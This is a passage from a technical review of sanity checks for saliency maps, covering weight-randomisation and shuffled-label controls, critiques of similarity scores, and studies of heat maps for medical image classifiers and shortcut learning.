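After five layers, the two explanations are nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues applied this rule to a real photograph of a cat and a dog, and the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same.

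Sixt and colleagues tested eight such methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR10 network, and only DeepLIFT remained sensitive to the later layers. DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference image, such as a blurred copy, and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When they separated the two kinds of contribution, DeepLIFT lost its sensitivity too, as their theory predicted. Not every form of LRP has this fault. In networks with ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, which does not converge in this way.

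### Signs, inputs and tasks

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in 2018 to the use of absolute values. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports that they showed integrated gradients passes the cascading test when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues give both versions in their published paper and agree that the signed correlation vanishes, but they warn that a viewer would still see the bird. Both results are right, and the display determines which one matters. An overlay with a single colour scale for importance shows a radiologist absolute values, so the less favourable result applies.

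In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text. They also attribute high similarity to multiplying by the input, the effect shown earlier with lit and dark pixels. Like Yona and Greenfeld's, their results are a reason to run the test on the model and task in question instead of relying on a method's general reputation.

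### Similarity scores reward noise

Binder and colleagues' objection to the scores themselves is more damaging. They prove that, if the maps have non-negative covariance, expected SSIM is lowest when this covariance is zero. Independent noise has zero covariance, so a method that draws random maps gets the best possible score.

A partly noisy method benefits too. Suppose a method always draws the same outline of the object, whatever the weights, and adds noise that changes with the weights. If the noise has $v$ times the variance of the outline, the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is

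$$r = \frac{1}{1+v}.$$

Without noise, the correlation is 1 and the method fails the test. When the noise has four times the variance of the outline, the correlation is 0.2 and the method appears to pass, although the outline, its useful part, still doesn't depend on the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks fluctuate much like noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test's ranking with an occlusion test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, as evidence that the ranking is wrong. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they took the 30 regions that a map scored highest, replaced them one by one with blurred versions, and measured how far the network's score fell (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, preprint). Blurring the regions scored highest by guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP lowered the network's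 score more than blurring those scored highest by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below those last three methods.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the proof. Blurring removes edges and fine texture, so a map that marks edges might do well whether or not it reflects the network. Including an edge drawing in the comparison would have tested this, but the paper did not do so. Five of the paper's six authors helped to invent LRP, one of the methods that had done poorly on the randomisation test, though this does not affect the mathematics.

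### What survives randomisation from the top

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should change only partly when the lower layers keep their trained weights. They write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the random upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, that pixel cannot affect the output, whatever $g$ is. They kept VGG-16 trained up to layer 12 and randomised the rest five times. The LRP maps still marked a fish's outline and a golf ball, and assigned little relevance to the surface of a lake.

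Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to dominate whatever random weights lie above them. Take two equally large groups of inputs to a unit, one with activations $K$ times as strong as the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan K}{\pi},$$

which is about 6% for $K = 5$.

Architectures with skip connections, such as ResNets, preserve even more, because these connections copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, and the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals. They used LRP to map the two routes separately. The map for the random layer changed a great deal, but the map for the skip connection hardly changed and contributed most of the total. Because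 the network's output had changed only in part, a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

This argument applies to partial randomisation. It does not justify guided backpropagation's maps still looking the same in the final step of the cascade, where every layer is random. Nie and colleagues' analysis explains that result better. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they recommend using the test only to establish whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes.

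### Repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and random networks, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. Averaging removes much of the noise that lowers similarity. On ImageNet, the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad rose strongly, while that of guided backpropagation hardly changed, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

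The second repair does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins, computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ from the share $p_i$ in each bin, and measures the relative rise after full randomisation:

$$q = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}.$$

If the trained network's map has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in four bins, its entropy is 0.94. If the random network's map fills the bins equally, its entropy is 1.39, and $q$ is 0.47. A positive score fits the expectation that a random network gives a less informative map.

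Entropy computed this way avoids the bias towards noise in pixelwise comparisons but, unlike them, ignores where the values are. The score $q$ would be zero if the bright patch moved from a chest drain to the lung and kept the same values, and positive if a method kept drawing the same outline but spread its values over more bins.

Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on the new score, reversing the 2018 order. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a form of LRP sometimes ranked slightly below random maps. Hedström and colleagues then measured how consistently each test behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. In all 16 settings, at least one repaired version scored higher than the original test, with gains from 0.001 to 0.14, but no version came close to 1. Every method's explanations changed to some degree under randomisation, so all the methods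 pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. That test therefore can't help anyone choose between them unless the experimenter sets a minimum change in advance.

### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the test widely to support new methods, often without the repairs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still gives guided backpropagation as the example of failure in its map of hidden choices and their consequences. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections to top-down randomisation and calls the test a complementary diagnostic, but still interprets lower similarity as stronger dependence on the weights, which Binder and colleagues reject.

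*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test for its original purpose. Its maps resemble edge drawings, so the researchers compared maps from a pretrained network and a fully random one on 100 ImageNet images. The average correlation was 0.278, and the marked regions overlapped in 0.042 of their combined area. These figures are good evidence that the method does more than trace edges.

A single similarity score can still mislead. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate the importance of image patches called superpixels, kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86 on VGG-16 and a vision transformer despite a low rank correlation. The patches come from the image, so their borders stay in place while their importance changes. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method for explaining how close two images are in a network's internal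 representation. Randomising single layers gave rank correlations of about 0.1 for three layers but 0.92 for another.

Tests on vision transformers are less thorough. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of DeiT-small, starting from the top block, and relied on example maps to show that the explanations broke down. Part of the original signal could survive this procedure, because transformers have skip connections around their attention layers and the other trained layers were left in place. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten randomly chosen layers and scored each method by one minus the absolute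 correlation, so noisy explanations also score well.

### Random weights or shuffled labels

Randomising weights requires no training, so an experimenter can apply it to any finished classifier whose weights are available. It can also show which part of the network a method depends on. If a method used only the filters in the first layer, its map would stay the same until the final step of the cascade and then change. A memorising control can't show this, because its first-layer filters are much the same as the trained network's.

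A method whose explanations depend mainly on the first-layer filters would still pass a comparison between the trained network and a fully random one, because full randomisation destroys those filters too. Training on shuffled labels would expose this problem, because it leaves the filters largely intact while removing the link between image and diagnosis.

A random network may also be too broken to make a useful comparison. In *Playing the network backward*, the output of the fully random ResNet-50 no longer depended on the superpixels, so LIME and KernelSHAP returned blank maps, which the researchers counted as having zero similarity to the originals. This result shows only that the network had stopped responding to the image. A memorising network still responds to the image, and it fits its training images almost perfectly. It is therefore closer to the kind of classifier a hospital should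 worry about, which performs well on its training scans but has not learned to recognise the disease.

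## Randomisation controls on medical images

Chest X-rays look much more alike than ImageNet photographs do. Every frontal X-ray shows ribs, a heart and two lungs in roughly the same places, and the disease may occupy only a small part of one lung. Two patients' heat maps can therefore look similar because their anatomy is similar, so similarity scores need a baseline from the same kind of image.

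In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, with 10,675 images for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. They trained two networks pretrained on ImageNet, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, to detect each disease. The eight methods included smooth integrated gradients, which averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image, and XRAI, which uses integrated gradients to score whole regions instead of single pixels.

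They judged each method on four criteria: how well its maps located the disease, whether the maps changed when the weights were randomised, how similar the maps were between two trained networks of the same architecture (repeatability), and how similar they were between trained networks of different architectures (reproducibility). Every method failed at least one.

### How much change is enough

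For the weight test, Arun and colleagues randomised Inception v3 from the top layer down and measured the SSIM between the original map and the map after full randomisation. The threshold for each method was the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps that the trained network had produced for different X-rays. A method passed if randomising all the weights changed a map more than switching to another X-ray did.

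Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed the randomisation controls for both pneumothorax and pneumonia. Integrated gradients and XRAI failed for both. The gradient, SmoothGrad and smooth integrated gradients failed for pneumothorax but passed for pneumonia.

Guided backpropagation had failed on ImageNet in 2018, while the gradient had passed. The threshold may explain part of this reversal, because it differs between methods. For example, if a method's maps for different patients have an average SSIM of 0.2, the method fails when randomisation lowers a map's similarity to the original to 0.25. A method with an average of 0.7 passes at 0.6, although its maps changed far less. Noisy methods such as the gradient probably have low thresholds, which makes the test harder for them.

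Ouerhani, Hadidi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion*, ran the weight test on Grad-CAM with four correctly classified X-rays per network, two normal and two showing pneumonia. SSIM was between 0.09 and 0.48 for VGG-19 and between 0.05 and 0.43 for MobileNet-V2. For ResNet-50 it fell from about 0.5 to below 0.15 as the randomisation moved down the network. They conclude that Grad-CAM passes, but they had no baseline for comparison. Even an imperfect one would have helped, because in the pneumothorax experiment by Arun and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps from two properly trained networks also had an average SSIM below 0.5.

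This check has two larger problems. First, Ouerhani and colleagues kept VGG-19's convolutional layers at their ImageNet weights, trained only the new layers on top, and then randomised the convolutional layers. For this network, the fall in SSIM shows that the maps depend on features learned from ordinary photographs, but not that they depend on anything learned about pneumonia. Second, their best classifier, with 97.59% accuracy on held-out patients, is a separate program that combines features from VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2. The Grad-CAM maps explain the individual networks, so the check doesn't apply to the system they recommend.

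Valerio and Ticona (2026), in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, dealt with the first problem by randomising the newly trained layer separately. They kept the weights of six pretrained networks fixed and trained only a linear layer, the head, on top of each. They made Grad-CAM maps for the three convolutional networks. For the three vision transformers, they multiplied the activations entering the last block by their gradients.

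They also set a ceiling and a floor for the correlation between maps. They had trained 25 heads for each network, and the ceiling was the correlation between maps from one half of these heads and maps from the other half, which was 0.950 to 0.983. The floor was the correlation between the maps of two different images of the same class. With a random head, the correlation with the original map fell to between 0.025 and 0.191 over 24 images, and for two networks it was below the floor. Since only the head had learned from cattle photographs, this is good evidence that the maps depend on that learning. The ceiling would probably have been lower if they had also retrained the networks under the heads.

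They then randomised the networks, using 12 images. Randomising only the last block brought the correlation with the original maps to between −0.070 and 0.105. LeGrad, however, a method for transformers that combines gradients of the attention maps from several blocks, produced maps that still correlated with the originals at 0.938 to 0.958 after the same change, although the predicted class had changed in 4 to 8 of the 12 images, depending on the transformer. Once all the blocks were random, the correlation was between −0.060 and 0.122.

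Binder and colleagues' argument about partial randomisation could excuse some of this, because the lower blocks kept their trained weights. But a map that hardly changes when the prediction does can't explain why the network chose one class over another, so Valerio and Ticona left LeGrad out of their paper and showed the other maps. Their average includes images whose predicted class stayed the same, so separate results for the images whose class changed would have been clearer.

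### Shuffled diagnoses

Fewer medical studies have trained a control on wrong labels. In the short paper *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) randomly flipped labels in the pneumonia collection and retrained the network. They used the Dice score (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) to measure how well each map overlapped with boxes that doctors had drawn around the pneumonia. Grad-CAM was the most sensitive to the flipped labels, while the scores for the gradient, smooth integrated gradients and XRAI hardly fell.

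The Dice score can miss a large change in a map. A map that marked little of the pneumonia at first has almost no overlap to lose, so its score can stay the same even if every bright spot moves. The choice of measure probably affected the weight test too. In this short paper, the gradient and smooth integrated gradients hardly changed under random weights, but both passed the test on the same collection in the longer paper, which used SSIM.

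Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) applied both controls to nine methods in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of the optic nerve disease glaucoma. They used 739 photographs of the back of the eye and kept 148 for testing. They trained four architectures on five splits of the remaining images, which gave 20 networks. For the label control, they retrained the networks after changing the labels of half the training images. With two classes, flipping a random half leaves the labels unrelated to the images.

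They compared the maps by region rather than pixel by pixel. In each map, they kept only the pixels with at least 75% of the map's highest value and calculated the share of these that fell in each of six sectors of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and in the background. This gave seven numbers per image, so they calculated the rank correlation between two networks from 1,036 numbers per network across the 148 images.

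With random weights, the correlations were at most about 0.25 in absolute value, so all nine methods passed. With the altered labels, guided backpropagation and Score-CAM had median correlations close to or above 0.50 for ResNet50 and Xception, and guided backpropagation reached 0.75. Score-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each grid by the score the network gives to a copy of the image masked by that grid. Sigut and colleagues discarded both methods. They would have kept them if they had used only the weight test, which supports using both controls.

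In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) ran both tests on functional MRI scans, which record brain activity. Their networks identified what a person was doing or experiencing, such as moving a hand or feeling heat. They produced memorising networks by training on shuffled labels for 1,000 passes through the data.

| Task | Training accuracy, shuffled labels | Validation accuracy, shuffled labels | Guessing |
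|---|---|---|---|
| Heat or social rejection | 94.9% | 55.3% | 50% |
| Five body movements | 76.0% | 22.5% | 20% |
| Four kinds of picture held in memory | 84.0% | 17.5% | 25% |

The networks clearly fitted many of the false labels, but only the first came close to the 95% that Adebayo and colleagues required. Thomas and colleagues compared maps by mutual information, which measures how much one map reveals about the other and is zero when they are unrelated. They judged the other methods against DeepLIFT. In both tests, the maps from four methods changed more than DeepLIFT's did: the gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many reference scans. The maps from SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, gradient times input and LRP did not consistently change more than DeepLIFT's.

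The verdicts on five common methods vary widely between these studies. For the brain scans, "pass" means the maps changed more than DeepLIFT's.

| Method | Pneumothorax, weights | Pneumonia, weights | Glaucoma, weights | Glaucoma, labels | Brain scans, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
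| Guided backpropagation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not tested |

Grad-CAM has the most consistent results. For the other methods, passing on one kind of scan with one measure does not reliably predict passing on a different scan or measure.

### Maps from retrained networks

The baseline for these comparisons is the similarity between maps from networks retrained on the true labels. Arun and colleagues measured this similarity using two separately trained Inception v3 networks. XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, at 0.176 and 0.270. When they compared maps from Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, XRAI was again the most consistent, at 0.487 and 0.754.

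XRAI's high repeatability is weak evidence in its favour, because XRAI also failed the weight test on both diseases. An edge drawing would be perfectly repeatable because it depends only on the image, not on the model. Repeatability is therefore useful only for methods that have already responded to a control.

Low repeatability is ambiguous too. Sigut and colleagues point out that several parts of an eye photograph may contain enough information to detect glaucoma, so two networks can reach the same accuracy by using different parts. Faithful maps of the two networks should then differ. Arun and colleagues treat some robustness to retraining as desirable, which makes sense for a doctor who wants a stable display, but the maps could change because the retrained network uses different parts of the image.

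In the glaucoma study, maps from networks trained on different splits had median correlations of roughly 0 to 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3. Correlations with maps from random-weight networks also reached about 0.25. So for these architectures, a low correlation with a control is weak evidence that the maps depend on learning to detect glaucoma, because retraining on a different split can lower the correlation about as much.

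Agreement between splits was higher for ResNet50 and Xception, sometimes above 0.5. These were also the two architectures on which guided backpropagation and Score-CAM had failed the label test. Their high correlations might partly reflect how similar any two ResNet50 or Xception networks are. We can't tell from the results of Sigut and colleagues, because they had already discarded the two methods before comparing the splits. Thomas and colleagues, by contrast, found that maps generally varied little across ten training runs on brain scans.

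Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that any claim that a model's explanations are stable should name the saliency method, just as a claim of statistical significance should name the test. They trained three architectures to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared two stages of the same training run. Most of each network still had its ImageNet weights at the first stage and had been fine-tuned by the second. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that corrected errors could not account for the changes.

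The maps came from LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM that weight the grids differently. Overlap here is the area marked at both stages divided by the area marked at one or both stages.

| Architecture | LayerCAM overlap | LayerCAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ overlap | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
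| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

Elangovan and Ting rely mainly on overlap to measure stability. By that measure, InceptionV3 is the most stable with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is last with both methods, so only the top two change places. The correlations rank the architectures in exactly the opposite order to overlap for both methods, which is a bigger problem. Stability therefore depends on the measure as well as on the model and the method.

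Broad maps could produce this pattern. If two unrelated maps each mark a share $a$ of the image, their expected overlap is about

$$\frac{a^2}{2a-a^2} = \frac{a}{2-a}.$$

Two unrelated maps that each cover seven eighths of an image would have an overlap of about 0.78. Elangovan and Ting counted every pixel above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which may well have marked large areas. Their experiment also compares two stages of one training run, so it doesn't measure how much the maps would differ between separate training runs of the same architecture.

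### What a pass leaves untested

A map can depend on the weights and still miss the disease. Arun and colleagues measured how well the maps located the disease using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the expert's outline, and recall is the share of outlined pixels that the map marks. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off for marking a pixel changes, and a perfect map scores 1.

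| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smooth integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' outlines, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The networks in the last row were a U-Net, which outlines regions, and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes. Both were trained on the experts' marks, so it is not surprising that they did better than maps from classifiers trained only on yes-or-no labels. The average outline is a more useful comparison because it ignores the patient's X-ray. Only XRAI did significantly better than the average outline. The three methods that passed the weight test on both diseases did not beat it on either disease.

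The random networks also show that passing the weight test is separate from locating the disease. Guided backpropagation passed the weight test on pneumonia, but its maps located the disease about equally well with a trained or a random network. XRAI failed the same test, but its maps located pneumonia better with trained weights. For SmoothGrad and smooth integrated gradients, maps from the random network located pneumonia better than maps from the trained one.

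A low score for locating the disease doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. As Arun and colleagues note, the classifier may have relied on a chest tube, much of which can lie outside the expert's outline.

Faithfulness has to be tested separately, usually with some form of occlusion. Thomas and colleagues set the highest-scoring points in each brain scan to zero and recorded how many they had to remove before accuracy fell to chance. The five best methods were DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, integrated gradients, LRP and gradient times input. Of these, only DeepLIFT SHAP had also done well on the two randomisation tests.

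Part of this conflict may come from setting points to zero. Suppose a network computes the score $S = 3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 5$. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks $x_1$ first, but setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by only 0.3. Gradient times input gives (0.3, 5), which ranks $x_2$ first, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the score by 5. Both maps describe the network correctly, but setting points to zero favours the second. Multiplying by the input can also keep maps similar after randomisation, so it may improve a method's result on the removal test and worsen it on the randomisation test.

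The less faithful methods agreed better with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans and with earlier brain research. Thomas and colleagues suggest this is because large groups of neighbouring points are active together, and a network may need only a few of them. A faithful map would then leave out much of the brain area that a neuroscientist expects to see.

The way researchers remove parts of an image can change which explanation method looks best. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in order of importance, either by replacing them with a fixed brightness or by attention masking, which leaves them out of the transformer's calculation. They then measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence.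 A lower area means that confidence fell faster, as it should if the map found the important patches.

| Order of removal | Patches turned black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, removing them in random order reduced the network's confidence about as quickly as removing them in the order given by any of these maps, and slightly faster than the HiResCAM order. The black value lay outside the range of values in the test images, so the network was probably reacting to an unfamiliar picture. The maps differed from random order much more clearly with attention masking.

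Even with attention masking, a map's appearance was a poor guide to its score. In the paper's malignant example, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both marked the lesion, but Grad-CAM scored much better across the test set. A map that marks a lesion also does not show that the classifier is reliable, since this one had an overall accuracy of 57% and identified 53% of the malignant cases.

Passing the weight test also does not show that a network is accurate. All six cattle networks passed on the maps that Valerio and Ticona chose to show, but the weakest correctly identified only 58.5% of healthy animals. No veterinary specialist had assessed whether the maps highlighted blisters or lumps.

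Valerio and Ticona also trained a simple classifier on copies of the photographs shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, in which no blister or lump is visible. Averaged over the three classes, it identified 52.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 90.6% for the best full network. It found 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases, probably because those photographs were often close-ups of a mouth held open by gloved hands. The large networks could have relied on the same cue, and their maps would still have changed when the weights were randomised.

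## Medical classifiers that fail on new data

Controls with random weights or shuffled labels test whether a heat map depends on what a network has learned. Clinical papers often use heat maps for the harder task of finding out whether a classifier trained on true labels will fail on new patients. In *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* (2022), Lihacova, Bondarenko and colleagues trained a network on a public archive of skin photographs. One map highlighted a marker on the skin, and they called this "the unmistakable sign of overfitting".

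It was more likely a shortcut. They report that coloured circular markers appear in about two hundred of the archive's images, all showing harmless moles. A classifier that relied on the circles would do just as well on new images from the same archive and fail only where the circles were missing or meant something else.

They also used this check on their own collection of 1,304 image sets, in which every image has a black alignment marker. The maps of one network, ConvNeXt, often highlighted the marker, so they judged the network overfitted. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.618 on training images and 0.559 on test images. The gap is small, and a network with such a low training score is far from memorising its training images. They thought the maps of their final network looked sound, but they acknowledge that its validation scores showed signs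 of overfitting.

### Correcting the maps without correcting the classifier

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, also started from the assumption that if a classifier fails on new data because it uses the wrong part of the image, training it to use the right part should improve both its saliency maps and its performance.

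The first test used artificial images with a known shortcut. Each of the 500 training images contains one or two crosses, and the network has to predict how many. A small box sits in the bottom left corner if there is one cross and in the bottom right if there are two. In the validation and test images the corners are swapped, so a network that relies on the box gets every answer wrong. An ordinary ResNet-18 did so, with an AUC of 0.

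They then compared five ways of steering a network towards a marked region, in this case the crosses. Masked training shuffles all the pixels outside the region. ActDiff gives the network both the intact image $x$ and the shuffled version $x_m$, and penalises any difference between the internal features $o$ that they produce:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_m) - o(x)\rVert_2,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training has a similar aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two versions apart from their features. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalise gradients outside the region.

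All five methods reduced the reliance on the box, although GradMask and RRR trained unstably and never performed as well as the others. The maps moved away from the box with every method except masked training, yet the network trained that way still classified new images well. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the region can also respond to similar features outside it. For example, a filter for the arm of a cross might respond to the edge of a box. If it responds about equally to a box in either corner, the response need not change the classification. So a map that highlights a marker does not prove that the classifier will fail on new images.

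The medical experiments used two collections of chest X-rays, each with a built-in shortcut. The first combined images from the NIH and from PadChest, another public collection, and the task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the disease came from PadChest, while in the validation and test sets, 90% came from the NIH. The second collection was built the same way, with pneumonia as the disease and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in place of the image source. The training sets had 5,542 and 2,696 images, respectively.

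For each map, Viviano and colleagues marked the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the target region contained. They then divided the area where the marked pixels and the target region overlapped by the total area the two covered. The table shows this ratio for integrated gradients, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training method | AUC, site shift | Overlap, site shift | AUC, view shift | Overlap, view shift |
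|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, trained and tested without the shortcut | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

ActDiff raised the AUC under the view shift from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps overlapped less with the pneumonia than before. GradMask raised the overlap of plain gradient maps from 0.10 to 0.17, the same as for the ordinary network trained without the shortcut. Someone comparing only this overlap would have rated the two networks equal, but GradMask's AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing, and the ordinary network's was 0.76.

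These results led Viviano and colleagues to doubt that saliency maps can show whether a model is overfitted. Occlusion maps gave similar results, so the problem isn't limited to gradient-based maps. Maps for correct and incorrect predictions showed no obvious difference on the medical images, though they clearly differed on the artificial ones.

The maps were somewhat informative. Without the shortcut, the ordinary network had a higher overlap in both collections, and its average maps put less weight on the shoulders. But a hospital with a single classifier could not see these differences, because it has neither the averages over many images nor the better network needed for comparison.

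A shortcut can lie in the same part of the image as the signs of disease, which is one likely reason for the weak link. X-rays taken from the front and from the back differ across the lungs, shoulders and torso, so a network can recognise the view from pixels inside the lungs, where a radiologist expects to see pneumonia. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their training methods cannot remove a shortcut inside the target region. They also used small samples with large shifts, saw wide variation between training runs for some methods, and say that other settings may show a stronger relationship.

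Another weakness is the target region for the enlarged hearts, a circle that left out only the edges of the X-ray. A high overlap with this circle means that the map highlighted little at the edges, not that it highlighted the heart. The pneumonia boxes are a better test of location.

Ordinary validation would not have caught these failures either. In a further experiment, Viviano and colleagues gave the validation set the same shortcut as the training set, while the test set reversed the link between disease and source. The ordinary network's AUC fell from 0.96 in validation to 0.64 in testing for the site shift, and from 0.92 to 0.37 for the view shift.

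### Memorised patients and medical centres

Other shortcuts are even harder to locate on a map. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, list several cases from earlier research. A model that predicted the response to chemotherapy from breast MRI scans had memorised the patients' anatomy. In a study that predicted cancer survival partly from tissue slides, patterns specific to each medical centre predicted survival. Large general-purpose pathology models have also memorised medical centres.

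If a network recognises a patient by the shape of her breast, its map would highlight breast tissue, which a sound classifier should also use. A medical centre's staining may affect the colour of a whole slide, so a network whose map highlights the tumour could be using the tumour's structure, its colour or both.

The better check for memorised patients is to keep all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set. *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs* (Moncher, Traboulsi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,682 image crops of the bone around dental implants. The crops came from only 51 women, about 33 per woman, so a random split would have put images of the same jaws in both sets. The average AUC was 0.713.

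They also inspected Grad-CAM maps, but only to check plausibility, and say that the maps cannot fully rule out patient-specific or shortcut learning. This caution is justified because the women with osteoporosis were on average ten years older than the others, and the maps would also highlight bone if the classifier were detecting age from it. An exploratory analysis found no stable effect of age, but with 51 patients it could easily have missed one.

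Schirris and colleagues argue that a heat map is a measurement, and that an explanation should be a statement that predicts what the model will do. They tested one such statement, that well-organised tissue lowers the risk score, on a model that estimates risk from slides of bowel cancer. When they moved a small window across a slide so that it gradually took in healthy glands, the score went up. Grad-CAM highlighted the glands, but only the change in score showed that the statement was wrong. The same procedure could test a suspected shortcut if the window can include or leave out the feature, which is not possible with a stain that covers the whole slide.

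### Maps that narrow during training

*The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that maps do change as a network overfits. The researchers trained VGG11 on about 10,000 photographs in ten classes and made Grad-CAM maps throughout training. Early maps covered most of the main object. Later maps covered only small details, while the gap between training and test performance grew.

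To counteract this, they developed SGDrop, which switches off the 1% of internal features that contribute most to the correct class during training. On the same ten classes, SGDrop raised the test accuracy of a larger network, VGG16, from 67.2% to 81.0%. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, the share of each VGG16 map that was above half of its maximum was 0.01 after ordinary training and 0.14 with SGDrop.

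A narrow map isn't necessarily a sign of overfitting. The maps narrowed and the gap grew with training time, so both could have happened together without one causing the other. Training a network for equally long on far more photographs would help show whether maps also narrow when the gap stays small. SGDrop doesn't settle the question, because it directly penalises reliance on a few features and so should widen the maps whether or not it improves accuracy.

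The measure of width is also sensitive to a single peak. In a map with four cells scored 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, all four are above half of the maximum. If the first score rises to 1.3, half of the maximum becomes 0.65, and only that cell still counts. The measured area falls by three quarters, although the other three scores are unchanged.

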